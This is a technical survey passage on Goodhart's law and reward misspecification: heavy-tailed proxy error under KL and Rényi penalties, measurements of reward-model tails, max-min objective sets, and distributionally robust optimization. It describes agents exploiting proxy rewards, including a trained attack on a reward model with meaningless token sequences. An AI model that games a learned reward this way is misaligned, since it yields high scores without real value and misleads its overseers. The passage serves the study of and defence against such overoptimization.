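The KL inequality gives no limit if E_μ[exp(t e)] is infinite for every t > 0. This happens when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed under μ, then for any target M and any KL budget, however small, some policy stays within the budget and has an average score above M.

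The construction takes all outcomes that score above some high threshold t and multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so that their total probability becomes c/t. These outcomes then contribute at least c to the average score. The KL divergence from the original distribution is at most about c/t times the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the original total probability of these outcomes. If the scores have a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t increases.

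For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1. Under μ, errors above 10,000 have a chance of one in a trillion. Raising it to 0.001 adds at least 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 to the average proxy score. (The actual figure is 15, because errors above 10,000 average 15,000.) The density ratio for these outcomes is a billion, but its logarithm is only 20.7, so the KL divergence is about 0.001 × 20.7 − 0.001, or 0.02 nats. The chi-squared divergence is about 0.001²/10⁻¹², which is a million. Moving further out gives a larger gain for less KL:

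| Errors above | Chance under μ | Chance under π | Added to average score | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻³ | 15 | 0.02 | 10⁶ |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 15,000 | 0.0045 | 10¹⁶ |
| 10¹² | 10⁻³⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 1,500,000 | 0.00007 | 10²⁴ |

A limit on chi-squared divergence prevents all of this. The standard deviation of the error is 0.87, so an agent with a chi-squared divergence of at most 1 can't raise its average error by more than 0.87. But this limit fails too if the tail is thick enough to make the standard deviation infinite. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t^1.5. Raising the chance of errors above 10²⁰ from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻¹⁶ adds 30,000 to the average score, with a chi-squared divergence of only 0.01. The cap on density ratios still works here, because the average error under μ is finite.

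In Kwa and colleagues' theorem, the true value of the high-scoring policy depends on the tails of V. If V is light-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, the average of V returns to its level under μ as the KL divergence vanishes. The agent then has an enormous score but does no better than the baseline, and no worse. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* makes the same distinction between a weak Goodhart's law, where overoptimizing is useless, and a strong one, where it is harmful.

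The same theorem also implies a risk of real harm when applied to −V instead of U. If disasters are heavy-tailed under μ, some policies with almost no KL divergence have arbitrarily large average losses. The agent has no reason to choose such a policy unless the proxy happens to reward disasters, but if the proxy does, the KL penalty won't stop the agent.

A KL penalty works better when the error e is light-tailed, provided that e is independent of V under μ. The penalty multiplies each plan's probability by a factor proportional to exp(U/β), which is exp(e/β) × exp(V/β). Because e and V are independent, V shifts exactly as it would if the proxy were perfect. If both are normal with standard deviation 1 and β is 0.5, the average of each rises by 2, and the total KL divergence is 4 nats. Half of that divergence comes from raising the error, but average true value still rises as β falls. Kwa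 and colleagues prove that it grows without limit if V has no upper bound.

They found similar results for an agent that considers only plans above a score threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the selected plans returns to its level under μ as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough, that average grows without limit.

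Independence between error and true value is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues expect it to fail in practice. In one of their examples, the true value V is normal with standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact for plans worth more than 1 or less than −1, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the rest. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of V, yet the highest scores go almost entirely to the noisy, middling plans. However high the threshold, the selected plans are worth about 1 at most. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law (2025)* analyses a case where large errors tend to come with low true values. True value then falls as the proxy rises, and falls more slowly when the tail is heavier, so a light tail does not protect against harm when error and value depend on each other in this way.

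Training won't necessarily find the policies in these theorems. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, the score and the divergence are more likely to grow together, so true value could grow too. They worry more about developers holding KL at a fixed level, because the agent can then raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme while the quality of its other answers declines.

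Putting an upper limit on the proxy would rule out unlimited scores, but it can introduce new errors. For instance, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to keep a huge loss from growing. Limiting U also doesn't limit the error, as the last plan in the worked case shows.

Zhang and colleagues tested how the choice of distance affects training. They used Rényi divergences, which include KL at order 1 and log(1 + χ²) at order 2. Higher orders penalize large density ratios more heavily. Their theorem bounds the average proxy score for some tails heavier than exponential, such as those that shrink like exp(−√x), but it doesn't cover power laws such as 1/x³.

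The experiments created heavy tails by raising a reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping the signs. This leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, so it wouldn't affect a quantilizer. Under the KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed during training. Under Rényi divergence penalties of orders 2 to 10, it generally rose and levelled off. Every run used the same penalty coefficient β, and a Rényi divergence of these orders is never smaller than the KL divergence, so some of the benefit may come from a heavier penalty rather than a better kind of penalty.

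### How thick the tails are in practice

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for the larger model's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

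Since random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also ran an automated search for token sequences that the larger model would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, but the chatbot would write it with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A chatbot that produced this text 1% of the time and otherwise behaved normally would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, for an increase in average reward of only about 0.026. A KL penalty is enough to discourage that. (The chi-squared divergence would be about 10⁵⁷⁸.)

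Newer measurements of ordinary text also suggest that reward scores have light tails. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search (2026)* shows two examples, each with 5,000 scores from a recent reward model for attempts at a competition mathematics problem. In both, the upper tail is close to that of a truncated normal distribution. Zhang and colleagues also describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. But when they trained a model to attack a reward model directly with meaningless token sequences, heavier tails appeared under the KL penalty. The reward kept rising, while a separate reward model's rating of the same outputs rose and then fell. Penalties of order 2 and 4 reduced both effects.

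Tail estimates are also easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, studied classifiers that rate the toxicity of text. The tail index is positive for power-law tails and zero for exponential ones. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 in the index between two models takes at least 31,400 prompts for each. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Several models also appeared to have very heavy tails, but only because the classifier squeezes its scores into the range from 0 to 1. After a transformation that undid the squeezing, the tails were light.

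Even a good estimate describes the tail only up to about the largest error in the sample. If errors exceed t with probability 1/t³, the largest of 30,000 draws is typically around 30, but the policy in the example above exploits errors above 10,000.

The measurements are also of scores rather than errors, and scores can be light-tailed even when errors are heavy-tailed. This happens when a proxy does not reflect rare disasters, because the heavy tails in the error and in V cancel. In the version of the worked case with ten million plans, every score lies between 0 and 2, but one plan is overestimated by about a million. Kwa and colleagues consider such cancellation unusual, and so argue that light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors.

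## The best worst case over a set of possible objectives

Robust optimization looks for decisions that turn out acceptably under every possibility in a stated set. To apply it to a learned objective, designers fix an ambiguity set S of objectives that could be the true one, and the agent makes the max-min choice. This is the distribution over plans whose worst average value over the set is highest:

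max over π of ( min over V in S of E_π[V] ).

If the true objective is in S, the average true value can't be lower than this number. If it isn't, the number guarantees nothing.

Suppose an agent can follow a familiar plan that is certain to be worth 0.5, or try one of two new plans. The proxy gives plan A a score of 0.8 and plan B a score of 1. The max-min choice depends on which errors the set allows:

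| Errors the set allows | Max-min choice | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 on A and on B | B | 0.9 |
| Up to 0.1 on A and up to 0.6 on B | A | 0.7 |
| Up to 0.6 on A or on B, but not on both | A coin flip between A and B | 0.6 |
| Up to 0.6 on A and on B | The familiar plan | 0.5 |

The last two rows allow the same error on each plan. But if only one of the new plans can be bad, the coin flip averages at least 0.6 whichever one is bad, because the good plan offsets it.

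Two of the earlier guarantees come from max-min choices over particular sets of objectives. The pessimism principle makes the max-min choice when each plan's value can vary within its own range, independently of the others. A quantilizer makes the max-min choice when the set contains every objective that the learned objective overestimates by no more than a fixed amount on average under μ.

If the set of possible objectives is too wide, the agent will copy ordinary behaviour or do nothing. In the 1,000-plan case, suppose any one plan could be worth −100 and the rest are worth what the proxy predicts. The agent can then randomize over roughly the top 450 plans and guarantee an average of about 0.55, much like the best quantilizer. If any number of plans could be worth −100, every choice guarantees only −100, so the agent will do nothing if that option is available and known to be worth zero.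 If people also know that ordinary behaviour is worth 0.4 on average, the agent gets the best guarantee by copying it.

### Objectives within an angle of the proxy

Karwowski and colleagues define their set by the angle between reward functions. Return is linear in occupancy, so each reward function has a direction in the polytope of occupancy measures along which return rises fastest. The set contains every reward function V whose direction is within an angle θ of U's.

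They use this picture to explain why true return often rises and then falls. If training starts from a policy inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, it can at first move straight along U, and true return rises as long as the angle between U and V is less than 90 degrees. When the path reaches a face of the polytope, it has to turn and follow the face.

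Suppose the new direction is 70 degrees from the proxy reward U. With rewards of length 1, each unit of distance still adds cos 70° = 0.34 to the proxy return. Suppose also that the true reward V lies on the side of U away from the new direction. If V is 10 degrees from U, it is 80 degrees from the new direction, and true return rises by 0.17 per unit. If V is 30 degrees from U, it is 100 degrees from the new direction, and true return falls by 0.17 per unit. Each further turn reduces the proxy gain per unit of distance and makes true return more likely to fall.

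The stopping rule follows from the same geometry. A step at an angle φ to U raises the proxy return by |U| cos φ per unit of distance. The least favorable V in the set makes an angle of φ + θ with the step, so its return falls when φ + θ exceeds 90°, that is, when cos φ < sin θ. The agent should therefore stop before the first step whose proxy gain per unit of distance is below |U| sin θ. In the example, the threshold is 0.17 for θ = 10°, so the agent continues, and 0.5 for θ = 30°, so it stops at the face.

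Up to that point, return has not fallen under any objective in the set. If the gain per unit of distance never increases along the path, the stopping point also has the best worst case of any policy on the path. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this condition holds for steepest ascent and expect it to hold approximately for most training methods. If the condition fails, the agent may stop at a worse point, but true return still doesn't fall. But if the assumed θ is too small, the agent may lose as much true return as it would without the rule. In the 1,000-plan case, the angle is about 94 degrees, so even the first step along U lowers true value.

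The max-min choice among all policies, including those off the path, maximizes

a − b tan θ,

where a is the length of the occupancy measure in the direction of U and b is its length at right angles to U. If we measure both from the occupancy of a trusted policy, the worst possible gain over that policy is |V| × (a cos θ − b sin θ). Moving along U earns a guaranteed gain, and any sideways movement reduces it. The worst case is a minimum of linear functions, so every local maximum over the polytope is also a global one.

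To test the stopping rule, Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 experiments in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and worlds with random transitions. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with another random reward. True return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the runs. With the stopping rule it never fell, but the agent gave up a good deal of reward:

| Type of world | Average true reward lost by stopping early | Median |
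|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20% | 10% |
| Grids | 29% | 21% |
| Grids with a safe path | 41% | 36% |
| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 44% |

These figures are for training with a bonus for random behaviour, and a second method gave similar results. Stopping early couldn't have helped in the four fifths of runs with no drop. At the stopping point, usually only one objective in the set is about to lose return, while most of the others would still gain from further training. The loss was smaller when θ was small.

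The agent can reduce this loss by asking for a better proxy when it reaches the stopping point. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if an expensive source of feedback can keep improving the proxy, and the known limit on the angle shrinks to zero, the agent ends at the best policy for V.

### Objectives correlated with the proxy

Liu and colleagues consider all objectives that have correlation r with the proxy under the base policy. For any policy, they find the worst of these objectives exactly.

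As before, z_U and z_V are the two rewards in standard-deviation units under μ, and d is the agent's occupancy measure. Let g be the agent's gain in z_U over the base policy, and let L = d/μ be its density ratio. We can split the agent's departure from μ into a part that follows the proxy and a remainder w that is uncorrelated with it:

L − 1 = g z_U + w.

The mean square of L − 1 under μ is χ², so the mean square of w is χ² − g². Any objective in the set can be split in the same way:

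z_V = r z_U + √(1 − r²) × e,

where e has mean zero and variance one and is uncorrelated with z_U. The agent's gain in V is the average of (L − 1) × z_V under μ, which is r g + √(1 − r²) × E_μ[w e]. An adversary who wants to make this as low as possible sets e to −w/√(χ² − g²). The worst gain in V is then

r g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²),

and the reward function that produces it is

z_V = r z_U − √(1 − r²) × (L − 1 − g z_U) / √(χ² − g²).

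This reward is low wherever the agent does something much more often than the base policy does and a high proxy score doesn't account for the difference. As with the earlier theorem, there is no guarantee if the agent does things the base policy never does.

The formula is the same as the one for the angle set, with r = cos θ, the proxy gain g in place of a, and √(χ² − g²) in place of b. The two differ only in how they measure distance, because chi-squared divergence gives extra weight to shifts towards rare behaviour.

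Suppose an agent raises the proxy by 1 standard deviation at a chi-squared divergence of 1.5. The remainder is then √0.5 = 0.71, and the guaranteed gain in V, also in standard deviations, depends on r:

| Correlation r | Exact worst case | Earlier bound (Laidlaw and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.11 | −0.12 |

Both columns reach zero at the same correlation because each is positive exactly when g exceeds √(1 − r²) × √χ². So the exact formula never gives a positive guarantee where the earlier bound gave none.

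The exact worst case can still be much tighter than the earlier bound. In the version of the worked case where the last plan is worth −50, a 0.5-quantilizer could lose up to 14.6 under the earlier bound, but its exact worst case is a loss of 0.81. For the agent that picks plans in proportion to their scores, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.007 to 0.015, which is the actual gain. This agent's departure from μ is entirely in the direction of the proxy, so w is zero and the adversary cannot lower the gain.

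### Results against the earlier penalty

Liu and colleagues trained agents to maximize the exact worst case and compared them with agents trained with the occupancy penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues, in the same five environments. The table gives each agent's worst-case gain over the base policy in standard deviations, and its return under the actual true reward (in thousands for glucose):

| Environment | Assumed r | Worst case, penalty | Worst case, max-min | True return, base policy | True return, penalty | True return, max-min |
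|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −19,600 | −268 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −5,310,000 | −63 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | −27.5 | −1.7 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Language model | 0.4 | −1.84 | −0.10 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | −1.51 | −1.37 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |

Max-min training improved the worst case in every environment. On the true reward, it did better than the penalty in the pandemic and glucose simulators and worse in the other three.

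However, all the agents' worst cases are negative, while copying the base policy guarantees zero. By the criterion they were trained on, all these agents are worse than the policy they started from. An exact max-min policy would guarantee at least zero, so the training didn't find one.

Part of the difficulty is the second network, which both methods use to estimate the density ratio. Liu and colleagues found that it had received too little training in the earlier work. Training it for longer raised the penalty method's worst case to −8.8 for glucose and to −1.09 for tomatoes, which is better than max-min. The data-dependent part of their bound on the network's error shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, the network found no behaviour outside the base policy's range, but Liu and colleagues suspect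 that it may have missed rare cases.

Choosing r is another problem. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one that gave the best worst case. This can favor optimistic assumptions because, for a given policy that raises the proxy, a higher assumed r always gives a better worst case. The guarantee depends on the actual correlation between the proxy and the true objective, which doesn't change with the assumed value. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating the correlation from a sample of cases with known true rewards and using the lower end of the confidence interval.

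The results also depended on r. In the traffic simulator, max-min training achieved a higher true return than the base policy when r was 0.3 or 0.4, but a lower one at the other seven values tested between 0.1 and 0.9.

### Narrowing the set with known features

The correlation set includes objectives that nobody would hold, such as one that penalizes a few arbitrary situations. Liu and colleagues therefore also tried a smaller set, in which the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with nonnegative weights. In the traffic simulator, the proxy's features are the cars' speed, acceleration and distance from the car ahead. An adversary can choose any such weights that keep the correlation with the proxy at r, but can't add features.

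Agents trained against this smaller set had worst cases within it of 0.20 standard deviations for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. The penalty method's worst cases over the same kind of set were −0.69 and −2.41.

But the true rewards depend on commuting time and the political cost of lockdowns, which the proxies leave out. When Liu and colleagues recomputed the worst cases with the true rewards' features, the positive figures fell to −0.12 and −0.17. In the pandemic simulator, the adversary put most of the weight on political cost. The worst cases for the agents trained against the broader set hardly changed, at −0.06 for traffic and −1.11 for the pandemic.

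The smaller set still produced good policies. Its agent had the best true return in the pandemic simulator (−9.9) and nearly matched the penalty method in traffic (−675 against −666). The positive guarantees failed because they covered only objectives built from the listed features, and the true objectives weren't.

### Reasons for choosing by the worst case

The max-min rule ignores how likely each objective is. One defence of it comes from how people choose when they don't know the probabilities. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single estimate of the second urn's contents can justify this, because it would have to make red and black both less than 50% likely. But the preference follows from max-min if someone thinks that between 40% and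 60% of the second urn's balls are red. In the worst case, a bet on either colour from that urn has a 40% chance of winning, compared with 50% for the first urn.

Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1989), give axioms for preferences of this kind. Anyone who satisfies them acts as if maximizing the lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions. Besides standard conditions such as transitivity, there are two important axioms:

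- Uncertainty aversion means that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. With the second urn, tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains.
- Certainty-independence means that mixing two options with the same sure payoff doesn't change which one is better. Standard expected utility theory requires this for mixtures with any third option, which leaves no reason to hedge.

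The coin flip between plans A and B in the opening example is a hedge of this kind. The axioms apply there if we treat the true objective as the unknown. Taking the minimum over all of S then amounts to allowing every probability distribution over S. The axioms also permit a narrower set of distributions, such as those that give every candidate a probability of at least 10%.

This argument supports the form of the rule but leaves the choice of set open. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the set from a person's preferences, so it reflects how cautious that person is and may not contain the true objective. The objectives also need a common scale, because doubling the values in one of them can change which is the worst case. Liu and colleagues therefore fix the mean and standard deviation of every candidate under μ.

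Max-min can also be far too cautious. Suppose plan A is worth 100 under one objective and 0 under another, while plan B is worth 1 under both. Max-min picks B even if the second objective has only a one-in-a-million chance of being the right one. Expected utility picks A unless that chance is above 99%. Minimax regret also picks A, because A is worse than B by at most 1, while B can be worse than A by 99.

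### The case for expected utility

The researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that an agent can avoid bad extremes without a worst-case rule if its objective includes everything its designers know. The post *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* describes an agent with a budget of 1,000 to spend on 1,005 variables. Spending x on a variable raises it from zero to √x. People care about five known variables and about 100 of the other 1,000, but the agent doesn't know which ones.

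If the proxy is the average of the five known variables, the agent spends 200 on each, which raises them to about 14 and leaves everything else at zero. If the agent instead maximizes the expected average of all 105 variables that matter, the best allocation raises the known variables to 8.2 and the others to 0.8, because each unknown variable has a one-in-ten chance of mattering. The expected average over the 105 is then 1.17, compared with 0.67 with the proxy.

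Max-min picks the same allocation. When the agent treats all the unknown variables equally, it makes no difference which 100 of them matter, so the worst case equals the expected value. No other allocation can have a better worst case, because a worst case never exceeds an expected value.

The rules differ when some of the unknown variables are much harder to raise. An expected-utility maximizer whose objective is the average almost ignores these "stiff" variables, whereas a max-min agent allocates resources as if all of them matter. Armstrong considers the neglect a mistake, because human value is fragile and some of these variables probably matter. He suggests making the objective the lowest of the 105 variables instead of their average. With about 40 stiff variables, at least one almost certainly matters, so the agent raises them along with everything else. The agent still maximizes an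 expectation, but the new objective makes it cautious.

*When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) gives a smaller example. A robot earns a reward of 1 for each turn it spends on the correct one of two squares, but it doesn't know which square is correct. If the left square is 50.1% likely to be correct, the robot maximizes its expected reward by staying there forever. But if each further turn on a square is worth slightly less than the one before, the best policy keeps returning to both squares, however unequal the probabilities.

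Abram Demski replies in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that a weighted average of slightly wrong objectives is another slightly wrong objective. An agent that maximizes it can sacrifice the true objective to satisfy the others. Suppose ten candidates each have a probability of 10%, and a plan gains 1 under nine of them but loses 8 under the true one. The plan's expected gain is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, so an expected-utility maximizer prefers it to doing nothing, while a max-min agent rejects it because it could lose 8.

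Expected utility does limit the sacrifice, however. Suppose the agent can always copy a baseline, so that the plan it chooses has an expected gain of at least zero. If the true objective has probability p, and no plan gains more than G under any of the others, then

loss under the true objective ≤ G × (1 − p)/p.

With p = 0.1 and G = 1, the loss is at most 9. The bound is useful when the possible gains are small, which diminishing returns help to ensure, but not when p is tiny or the gains are enormous. Armstrong makes a similar point in his reply to Demski. If the true objective falls steeply when a key variable is lost, a plan that destroys the variable will look bad even if the agent gives that objective only a modest probability. In the example, a loss of 100 instead of 8 would make the agent reject the plan.

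Demski also objects that the probabilities may be wrong. Experience can correct estimates that are repeatedly too high, but it does little to correct estimates for the extreme cases that a powerful search reaches, because the agent has rarely encountered them. Max-min doesn't need accurate probabilities, although people still have to decide which objectives to include. Armstrong argues in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* that any good reason for being conservative can go into the mixture of objectives, where the agent can weigh it against other gains.

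Neither rule protects something that no candidate objective includes. Armstrong's agent starts with a complete list of 1,005 variables, and Armstrong acknowledges that producing such a list is itself a challenge. If the list omitted a variable that people care about, an agent following either rule would devote nothing to it.

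## Building the ambiguity set from data

The sets in the last section depended on someone's judgement about an angle, a correlation or a list of features. Distributionally robust optimization builds the set from data instead. The set consists of probability distributions close to the one that the data suggest, and the decision-maker picks the plan with the lowest worst-case expected loss over them. Let ξ stand for the circumstances a plan may meet, such as which person the agent is serving, and let ℓ(x, ξ) be the loss from plan x in those circumstances. The chosen plan solves

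min over x of ( max over P in S of E_P[ℓ(x, ξ)] ).

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 worked out how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. They also state the basic guarantee that if S contains the true distribution with 95% probability, then with at least that probability the true expected loss of every plan is no higher than its worst-case expected loss over S. Because this bound holds for all plans at once, it holds for the plan an optimizer picks, despite the optimizer's curse.

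In the theory, the loss function is known and only the distribution is unknown. With a learned objective, people also don't know the true values, except in the cases they have examined. They can still estimate k, the average overestimate under μ, which determines how small a quantilizer's q can safely be. Each data point is a plan drawn from μ whose true value people have established, and its loss is how much the learned objective overestimates that value.

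### What each kind of set can contain

A moment set contains every distribution with certain summary statistics, usually a mean and variance within confidence limits computed from the data. Very different distributions can share these statistics. If we know only that the overestimate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the chance that it exceeds 10 could be as high as 1/(1 + 10²), or about 1%. For a normal distribution, the chance is below 10⁻²³. More data narrows the confidence limits, but even knowing the mean and variance exactly would not rule out the 1% case. Kuhn and colleagues therefore call the statistical guarantees of moment sets relatively weak.

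An f-divergence ball contains the distributions within a stated divergence of the data, where the f-divergences are a family of measures that includes KL and chi-squared. Its centre is the empirical distribution, which gives each of the n observed cases a probability of 1/n. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, showed how to choose the radius. For a one-sided 95% bound with chi-squared divergence it is 2.71/n, where 2.71 is the 90th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. By the chi-squared inequality used earlier for penalties, the worst-case average is then at most

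observed average + √(2.71/n) × observed standard deviation.

The margin shrinks like n^(−1/2), so quadrupling the data halves it. But the 95% guarantee holds only in the limit of large n. Kuhn and colleagues describe later work that gets the same rate for finite samples by limiting how complex the loss functions can be.

The 1,000-plan case shows why the limit matters. A sample of 100 random draws from μ will probably miss the last plan. If it does, every observed overestimate is zero, so the upper bound on k is also zero, although k is 0.102. With 10,000 draws, the last plan turns up about ten times. If it turns up exactly ten times, the bound is 0.155.

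The small sample fails because this kind of ball contains only reweightings of cases that people have seen. An outcome that never occurred keeps a probability of zero, whatever the radius. Reversing the KL divergence lets the ball include unseen outcomes, but then someone has to list them and say how bad they are. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) points out that the reversed ball contains only distributions that give every observed case a positive probability. It therefore never contains the true distribution if that distribution is continuous, because a continuous distribution gives any single value a probability of zero.

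A Wasserstein ball contains every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the empirical distribution. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. Moving 10% of the probability by 2 units, for example, is an average move of 0.2 units. The ball therefore includes distributions that give probability to outcomes that never occurred in the data, as long as those outcomes are close to observed ones or their probability is small enough.

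Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give a radius at which the ball contains the true distribution with probability 1 − η. They assume that the truth is light-tailed. When ξ consists of d numbers, with d above 2, and n is large enough, the radius is

(log(c₁/η) / (c₂n))^(1/d),

where c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on d and on the tails. The guarantee holds at finite n, but the radius shrinks only like n^(−1/d). Halving it takes 2^d times as much data, which is 1,024 times as much for ten numbers. Kuhn and colleagues note that this rate is essentially the best possible for a ball that has to contain the truth.

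The loss also has to change gradually. If moving ξ by one unit changes the loss by at most L, the worst-case average loss in a ball of radius ε is at most εL above the observed average. Without such a limit, the bound can be useless however much data there is. In an example from Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, ξ is always 0, and the loss is 0 at ξ = 0 and 1 at any larger value. The observed average loss is therefore 0, but a ball of any positive radius includes a distribution that puts all its probability slightly above 0, so the worst-case average loss is always 1.

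The 1,000 plans have the same defect. If we place them evenly along a line from 0 to 1, the overestimate jumps from 0 to 102 between neighbours 0.001 apart. L is then about 102,000, so a radius of 0.001 adds the worst overestimate, 102, to the bound on k.

| Set | Distributions it contains | How people set its size | Data needed to halve the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moment set | All those with roughly the observed mean and variance | Confidence limits on the mean and variance | No amount is enough once the moments are known |
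| f-divergence ball | Reweightings of the observed cases | Proportional to 1/n | 4 times as much |
| Wasserstein ball that contains the truth | Those reachable by moving observed cases a short distance on average | Proportional to n^(−1/d) | 2^d times as much |

### Faster rates for Wasserstein balls

The guarantee only requires the worst-case loss over the ball to exceed the true loss, which can happen even when the true distribution lies outside the ball. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) notes that containing the true distribution is sufficient but not necessary, and that the smallest radius that preserves the guarantee often shrinks much faster than the radius needed to contain the true distribution.

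Jose Blanchet and colleagues used this idea to justify a radius proportional to n^(−1/2), but only in the limit of large samples. Gao (2020) proved a finite-sample version in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. With high probability, the true loss of every plan is at most its worst case over a ball of radius about n^(−1/2), plus a remainder of order 1/n. The proof needs conditions on the smoothness and variety of the losses and on the true distribution, which must satisfy a transport inequality. *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (2024) later obtained finite-sample results without the transport inequality.

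The rate is also n^(−1/2) when the loss depends on ξ only through one weighted sum of its d numbers, as in linear prediction, because only errors in the distribution of that sum matter. Kuhn and colleagues describe an extension to losses that depend on k > 2 such sums, where the rate is n^(−1/k).

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn advise against using their own formula for the radius in practice because it is too cautious, and suggest testing different values on held-out data instead. This is sensible for ordinary sampling error, but a failure too rare to appear in the data can't influence the choice.

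Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, combine the two kinds of ball by smoothing the KL divergence with a small Wasserstein distance. They prove that a plain KL ball can fail for continuous distributions even when the loss is continuous. With the smoothed version, the probability that any plan's true loss exceeds its bound falls like e^(−rn), where r is the radius and n is the number of data points. At r = 0.001 and n = 10,000, e^(−rn) is about 0.005%. Their bound is nearly the tightest with this property. Because the guarantee requires a fixed radius, some of the caution remains no matter how much data arrives.

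A Wasserstein ball can also be too cautious because it limits only the total movement of probability mass, so an adversary can concentrate all of that movement in the region that matters most to the decision. Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, divide the space into regions and give each its own limit. This excludes many implausible distributions, but they calibrate the limits by simulation and leave finite-sample guarantees for later work.

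### Errors that more data won't remove

All these radii shrink with more samples because the empirical distribution gets closer to the one that generated them, but that distribution may not be the right one. Suppose raters consistently overrate flattering answers by 0.5. After 10,000 ratings with a standard deviation of 1, the f-divergence margin is 0.016, so the bound on how much the ratings overestimate flattering answers is too low by nearly 0.5.

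Protection against such errors needs a radius that comes from outside the data. Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, match the set to the flaw:

- For measurement errors of limited size, they suggest a Wasserstein ball in which no case can move further than that size.
- For outliers, they suggest a ball in total variation distance, which is the share of probability that differs between two distributions. Its radius reflects the fraction of outliers.
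- For data from a different population, they suggest a Wasserstein ball whose radius reflects the size of the shift.

The total variation ball protects against corrupted ratings, but the amount it adds to the bound doesn't shrink as the number of ratings, n, grows. If up to 1% of the ratings can be arbitrarily wrong and no loss exceeds 100, the ball adds as much as 0.01 × 100 = 1 to the bound for any n.

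Şen and colleagues shrink the ambiguity set by combining data sources. A small hospital might have a few records of its own patients and many from a large medical centre whose patients are different. Each source gives an ambiguity set, and the true distribution should lie in all of them, so the hospital only has to guard against distributions in their intersection. Finding the exact worst case is computationally hard, but Şen and colleagues derive upper bounds that are much easier to compute. The method assumes that each set is wide enough to account for its own source's flaws. If raters everywhere share a bias that nobody has allowed for, the intersection can exclude the true distribution.

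Researchers have applied these sets to language models, mainly to guard against changes in users or prompts. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, consider a model whose future users have different preferences from the people who supplied its training data. They assume that rewards are linear in d known features and that the training data cover every combination of those features. Under these assumptions, they prove that the squared error in the learned parameters falls in proportion to d/n, the same rate as without robustness.

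*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) divides each answer into segments and lets an adversary put more weight on the segments with the highest training loss. Compared with the same training without the adversary, the method improved accuracy by 4.4 percentage points on a set of competition mathematics problems and by up to 2.7 points on a coding benchmark. The KL version of the method lost 2.4 points on another coding test. The adversary reweights losses that already depend on the learned reward, so an error in that reward also makes the worst case wrong.

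### Robust rewards and ensembles

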